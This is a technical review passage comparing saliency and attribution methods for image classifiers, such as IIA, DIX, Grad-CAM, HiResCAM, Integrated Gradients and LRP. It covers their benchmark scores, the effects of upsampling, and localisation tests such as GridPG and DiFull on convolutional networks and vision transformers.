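IIA3 and DIX3 are the full versions of the two methods. IIA3 nests its paths and includes the image, whereas DIX3 averages maps from separate hidden paths. With the predicted class for both, they score as follows:

| Test | Better | ResNet101, DIX3 | ResNet101, IIA3 | ViT-B, DIX3 | ViT-B, IIA3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEG | High | 57.13 | 56.63 | 56.94 | 57.68 |
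| POS | Low | 17.11 | 16.19 | 14.85 | 14.96 |
| INS | High | 48.91 | 49.12 | 50.59 | 50.71 |
| DEL | Low | 13.36 | 12.74 | 12.16 | 12.25 |
| ADP | Low | 16.02 | 12.84 | 35.58 | 34.05 |
| PIC | High | 37.29 | 42.91 | 27.41 | 30.41 |
| SIC | High | 78.12 | 79.92 | 69.11 | 69.68 |
| AIC | High | 76.34 | 76.12 | 65.03 | 64.46 |

On ViT-B, IIA3 and DIX3 differ by less than a point on six of the eight scores, and DIX3 is ahead on POS, DEL and AIC. Across all five classifiers, IIA3 scores better in 31 of the 40 comparisons and DIX3 in eight, with one tie. But the difference is less than a point in 27 of the 40, including all eight on ViT-S.

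IIA3 is fairly consistently better, but only slightly, and it needs far more interpolants. Most of its larger leads are on ADP and PIC. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpolating the image, because the two methods also use different layers and combine them differently.

Within IIA, the third path adds little. For the true class, going from IIA2 to IIA3 on ResNet101 improves NEG by 0.67 points, POS by 0.91 and SIC by 1.81, while ADP and PIC get very slightly worse. On ViT-B, it improves the scores on seven tests, most by less than a point, and worsens ADP by 1.56. Adding layers to DIX also has mixed effects. On ResNet101, DIX3 does better than DIX2 on NEG, INS, SIC and AIC and worse on the other four tests.

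The differences are larger on ConvNext, where IIA3 leads DIX3 by 1.96 points on NEG, 1.37 on INS and 5.72 on ADP, and six of the eight differences exceed a point. ConvNext normalises its pooled features before the final linear layer, so even the logit's gradient changes along a hidden path. It is therefore a better network than ResNet101 for testing what each path contributes, but Barkan and colleagues did not run IMG, ACT or DIX1 on it.

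## Whether a hidden-layer map explains individual pixels

The last activation grid of ResNet101 has 49 cells, while a 224×224 photograph has 50,176 pixels. Methods that compute their scores on this grid, such as Grad-CAM and IIA2, must fill in the scores of about a thousand pixels from each cell.

Upsampling usually uses bilinear interpolation, which places each score at the centre of the cell's 32×32-pixel square and blends neighbouring scores in between. If two neighbouring cells score $a$ and $b$, a pixel a quarter of the way from the first centre to the second gets $0.75a + 0.25b$. Away from the line between the centres, the blend includes four cells. This formula alone determines how a cell's score spreads over the pixels and how the pixels within a square rank, regardless of how the early layers combined those pixels. Upsampling is therefore reasonable only if a cell depends mostly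 on the pixels beneath it.

### How much of the photograph a cell can see

A cell's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. Each 3×3 filter extends the field by one position in every direction, and in later layers one position covers many pixels. In VGG-16, a cell in the last convolutional layer covers 16×16 pixels but has a receptive field of 196×196, so a cell near the centre can respond to 77% of a 224×224 photograph. In ResNet101, the receptive field is more than 900 pixels wide, so every cell can respond to every pixel.

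These widths overstate the problem. Pixels near the edge of a receptive field usually have little influence on the cell because fewer routes through the network lead from them to it.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a version of VGG-16 that makes the effect on a map easy to measure. Its classification layers receive no input from the bottom nine rows of the last 14×14 grid. The remaining five rows correspond by position to the top 80 rows of pixels, but their receptive fields reach down to row 170, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The network still reached 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.5% without the restriction.

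One method Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested was HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that Draelos and Carin proposed in 2020. It correctly gave the nine unused rows of cells a score of zero, but after upsampling, its map was blank over 61% of the image. The strip between the two boundaries, 37% of the image, could affect the class score but could never appear in the map. They did not measure how strongly the strip affected the score. Layer-wise IG and DIX1 would leave the same strip blank, because they also give zero to a cell whose gradient is always zero.

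### Maps that highlight unused regions

Grad-CAM has the opposite problem, because it applies one averaged gradient to a channel's whole activation map. Suppose a channel has two cells, both with an activation of 3, and the gradient of the class score is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.5 and gives both cells 1.5, although the second has no effect on the score. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which gives 3 and 0.

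To see how often this matters, Taimeskhanov and colleagues made 100 images by joining the top 170 rows of one animal photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class. They made 100 more by asking an image generator for one animal stacked on top of another. In both sets, the lower animal lies mostly or entirely where the network cannot use it. They divided the Euclidean norm of the map over the unused strip by the norm of the whole map. The ratio for Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on the joined photographs and 21.6% on the generated images. The ratio for HiResCAM was zero on both sets, and the ratios for the six other methods were between 19.9% and 51.7% on the joined photographs.

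A uniform map would score 49%, so Grad-CAM favours the part that the network can use. The norm also makes the error look larger than it is, since a ratio of 22.7% means the strip accounts for only about 5% of the sum of the map's squared values. Still, someone looking at such a map could conclude that the network had used the lower animal.

The error does not depend on training. Taimeskhanov and colleagues consider an untrained network with one convolutional layer and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the grid. They prove that if there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the image is not black, including in that half.

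Apart from setting negative values to zero, HiResCAM is layer-wise IG with a zero baseline and a single step. The objection to averaging gradients does not apply to layer-wise IG, or to DIX and IIA in convolutional networks, because they use each cell's own gradient. It does apply to Integrated Grad-CAM and RSI-Grad-CAM, which give each channel one weight for all positions.

The objection does not apply to the last grid in ResNet101, where every cell in a channel has the same gradient. So Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map there, up to a constant factor, when they explain a logit.

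### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM usually explains only the last layers of a network, whereas IG at the pixels explains all of them. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele argued that comparing the two is unfair because explaining only the last layers is much easier. They ran every method at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer of VGG11 and ResNet18. They extended the study to seven convolutional networks in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023).

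Their test images are 2×2 grids of photographs, each of which the network classifies with at least 99% confidence on its own. A map explains the class of one photograph, the target. With $m_p$ for the map's value at pixel $p$, the localisation score is

$$L = \frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{target}} \max(0, m_p)}{\sum_{p} \max(0, m_p)} ,$$

the share of positive attribution that falls on the target. A uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. There are three versions of the test:

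- GridPG, which Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2021, passes the whole grid through the ordinary network.
- DiFull passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives it its own classification head, so the other three cannot affect the score.
- DiPart passes the whole grid through the convolutional layers, but each head receives only the cells above its own photograph. The other three can affect the score only where receptive fields cross the border.

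GridPG can penalise a faithful map. In one grid with two breeds of dog, features of the second dog affected the score for the first, so a map that marked both was partly right. DiFull and DiPart avoid this problem by cutting the connections that let one photograph affect another's score. In both, the top-left and bottom-right photographs belong to the same class, which exposes methods that mark everything resembling the class whether or not the network used it.

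On GridPG, IG localised poorly when applied to the pixels, with positive attributions nearly as likely to fall outside the target as inside it. IG improved steadily in deeper layers, and at the last convolutional layer it localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did poorly except near the end of the network. Rao and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent difference between the methods comes from the layer at which researchers usually apply them.

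Their last-layer IG appears to interpolate the hidden activations and leave the image unchanged. They split the network into two parts, treat the first as preprocessing and apply each method to the second, with the activations as its input. They don't specify the baseline, but they used Captum, whose default is zero.

With a zero baseline, IG and Grad-CAM agree partly because of how they are calculated. Five of the seven networks, including ResNet101, average the last grid over all positions. For a logit, the positive parts of the two maps are then the same up to a constant factor, so $L$ must be about the same. Only VGG11 and VGG19, which have several layers after the last grid, test the claim. Gradient times activation, which has no path, also localised about as well as IG at this layer, so the path seems to contribute little there.

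The methods differ more clearly on DiFull. IG localised almost perfectly at every layer because the gradient with respect to a disconnected photograph is always zero, though at hidden layers it localised slightly less well when upsampling spread scores across the border. Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could affect the score, and did worse than on GridPG. This confirms the problem with averaged gradients, but an ordinary ResNet has no disconnected cells.

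Rao and colleagues describe DiFull as a coarse check that a faithful method has to pass. The check cannot show whether a map is right within the target, because a map with random positive values only there would still score 1.

DiPart gives some support to upsampling. In VGG19, receptive fields extend up to 118 pixels into a neighbouring photograph, yet IG and similar methods, applied at the pixels, gave attribution only to a small strip along the border. Most of a cell's evidence therefore seems to come from nearby pixels. The strip that HiResCAM missed may matter less than its 37% suggests, at least at its lower edge.

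### What smoothing recovers

IG scores poorly on GridPG partly because $L$ ignores negative values. Suppose the target has two pixels with attributions of 5 and −3, while each of the other three photographs has two with 4 and −5. The target then has 5 of the 17 units of positive attribution, so $L$ is 0.29. If we average the neighbouring pixels, the target gets 1 and the others get −0.5, so $L$ rises to 1. The pixel map already contained the information needed to locate the target, but neighbouring positive and negative values obscured it.

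Rao and colleagues smoothed the pixel maps with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation was a quarter of its width. On VGG19, IG with a 257-pixel filter localised better on GridPG than Grad-CAM did at the last layer, even though IG explained the whole network. The two methods also began to succeed and fail on the same images. These are the rank correlations between their localisation scores on GridPG, with the same figures for input times gradient:

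| Filter width in pixels | None | 9 | 17 | 33 | 65 | 129 | 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| IG, ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Input × gradient, VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Input × gradient, ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

For IG, the correlation peaks at a width of 129 pixels. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 32 pixels, which is also the width of one cell in ResNet152's last grid. IG has then lost most of its advantage in resolution, so much of the difference between IG and Grad-CAM on VGG19 seems to be noise at scales smaller than a cell. On ResNet152 the agreement remains moderate, so noise explains less of the difference there.

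This is close to a control that Barkan and colleagues left out of their ablations, a comparison of IG with hidden-layer maps at equal resolution. But $L$ measures only where positive attribution falls, and smoothing might help less when a test removes pixels.

Integrating matters more at the pixels than at the last layer. Smoothing improved IG's localisation in networks with and without batch normalisation, a step that centres and rescales activations. It improved input times gradient only in networks without batch normalisation, and stopped helping when Rao and colleagues added batch normalisation to VGG19. They argue that centring makes the signs of individual contributions nearly random, so that the information about direction is in the network's biases. Multiplying the input by a single gradient omits the effect of the biases, whereas IG's attributions must add up to the full change in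 score. This may be why smoothing still helps IG.

An alternative, SmoothGrad, averages the maps from several noisy copies of the photograph. Applied to IG on VGG11 and ResNet18, it localised worse on GridPG than filtering a single map, and it needed 15 times as many maps. On DiFull, however, filtering spread attribution into photographs that could not affect the score.

In a comparison with object outlines, smoothed IG did not quite catch up. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, blurred IG maps heavily and compared them with class activation mapping (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM, on photographs of 100 kinds of object. They measured average precision, which is high if the pixels inside the outline rank above the rest:

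| Method | VGG | Inception | ResNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the image, blurred | 55.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 | 54.8 |
| IG, blurred | 58.6 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 57.5 |
| CAM | 59.2 | 63.6 | 58.7 | 60.5 |

IG scored nearly the same as CAM on VGG but 6.3 points lower on Inception. A map made without a network, with a bright spot in the middle of every image, scored 46.7, so a good part of each score reflects where photographers place objects. Choe and colleagues were testing how well maps locate objects, which is a different question from whether the maps are faithful to the network.

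### Sending hidden scores back to the pixels

Instead of upsampling, one can use the early layers to trace each hidden score back to the pixels behind it. Let $c_j$ be the average gradient for hidden element $j$ along a hidden path, so that layer-wise IG gives the element a score of $c_j(z_j - z'_j)$. If we hold the $c_j$ fixed and apply ordinary IG to the function $\sum_j c_j h_j(x)$, pixel $i$ gets

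$$P_i = \sum_j c_j\,\mathrm{IG}_i(h_j),$$

where $\mathrm{IG}_i(h_j)$ is the pixel's attribution for activation $j$. With $z' = h(x')$, completeness holds, and the pixel scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. The extra cost is one ordinary IG calculation.

This combines a hidden path with a readout at the pixels. In the earlier two-pixel example, it keeps the hidden path's division of the score, giving each pixel 0.5, whereas IG gives them 0.75 and 0.25.

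For a ResNet101 logit, however, the $c_j$ at the last grid are constants, and the sum equals the logit minus its bias. Sending all the scores back to the pixels therefore reproduces the ordinary IG map, including its specks. With matching baselines, the scores in the smooth last-layer map and the grainy pixel map add up to the same total. The maps look different because upsampling spreads each cell's score over the pixels beneath it, while IG assigns scores to pixels using gradients through the early layers.

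Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) reduces the noise by changing how scores pass backwards. Rao and colleagues found that one version, which passes scores through the convolutional layers only along positive contributions, localised well at every depth, including at the pixels. When they reduced the extra weight on positive contributions almost to zero, localisation became poor, especially at the pixels. They explain that the rule preserves the signs assigned at the last layer, so the pixel map gets most of its localisation from that layer. Good localisation at the pixels is therefore weak evidence that the map reflects what the early layers do.

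LRP can also fail completely on DiFull, because it is not implementation invariant. Rao and colleagues added a layer to VGG19 with two extra neurons that summed the activations of the disconnected photographs with opposite signs. The two sums cancelled in the next layer, so the change did not affect the network's output for any input. LRP then gave nearly all of its attribution to the disconnected photographs, which could not affect the output.

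A third approach is to select hidden features before tracing them back. Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, look for a set of channels that guarantees the prediction whatever the other channels do. They call each channel a concept, though it need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Their network keeps activations between 0 and 1, averages each channel over all positions and ends in a linear layer. Write $z_q$ for the average of channel $q$, $\Delta_q$ for its weight for the predicted class minus its weight for a rival, and $\delta$ for the difference in biases. If only the channels in a set $S$ keep their values, the predicted class leads the rival by at least

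$$\Gamma(S) = \delta + \sum_{q \in S} z_q \Delta_q + \sum_{q \notin S} \min(0, \Delta_q).$$

For example, take $\delta = 0$ and three channels with $\Delta = (2, 1, -1)$ and values $(0.9, 0.5, 0.2)$. The first channel alone guarantees a lead of $1.8 - 1 = 0.8$, so the other two can be removed. The search starts with all the channels and removes one at a time, as long as the lead over every rival stays positive.

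To make a pixel map, Hoarau and colleagues apply IG along an image path to the chosen channels, each multiplied by its weight for the predicted class. This is equivalent to adding up only those channels' columns in Dhamdhere and colleagues' conductance table. Hoarau and colleagues also describe a version that uses DeepLift.

The guarantee covers the channels, not the highlighted pixels. Keeping those pixels and blacking out the rest would also change the activations in the chosen channels, which might change the prediction. The selection also isn't very sparse, since even the most thorough search kept an average of 354 of the 512 channels in a network that distinguishes cats, dogs and birds. One reason may be that the guarantee has to hold even for combinations of activations that no image produces. Hoarau and colleagues evaluate the search by its speed and the number of channels it keeps,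 and show the pixel maps only as examples.

### Tokens that have already exchanged information

Upsampling a hidden-layer map is harder to justify in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network. In a convolutional network, a cell's evidence comes from around its position, so upsampling mostly blurs the map. A transformer's token can take in information from any patch, so upsampling may put the evidence in the wrong place. If each patch token kept 90% of its content in every block and took the other 10% from elsewhere, only about 31% of the original content would have stayed in place throughout 11 blocks. Real networks don't mix tokens so evenly, and the actual share could be much higher or lower.

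DIX1 is the most vulnerable to this because it scales the attention matrix of the last block, where the tokens have mixed the most. Yet it outperforms GAE on ViT-B, which suggests that patch tokens still hold a lot of information about their own patches.

Tracing attention scores back to the pixels would not solve the problem, because the value vectors carry the content that moves between tokens. It would credit the pixels that made the class token attend to a patch, and those pixels could be in a different part of the photograph from the evidence.

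Rao et al. and Taimeskhanov et al. tested only convolutional networks, but one could build a similar test for a transformer. If we masked all attention between one quarter of the photograph and the rest, including the class token, that quarter could not affect the score, as in DiFull. Masking only the class token's attention to that quarter in the last block would be a harder test. The quarter could still affect the score through other tokens in earlier blocks, but a map based only on the last block's attention would give it zero.
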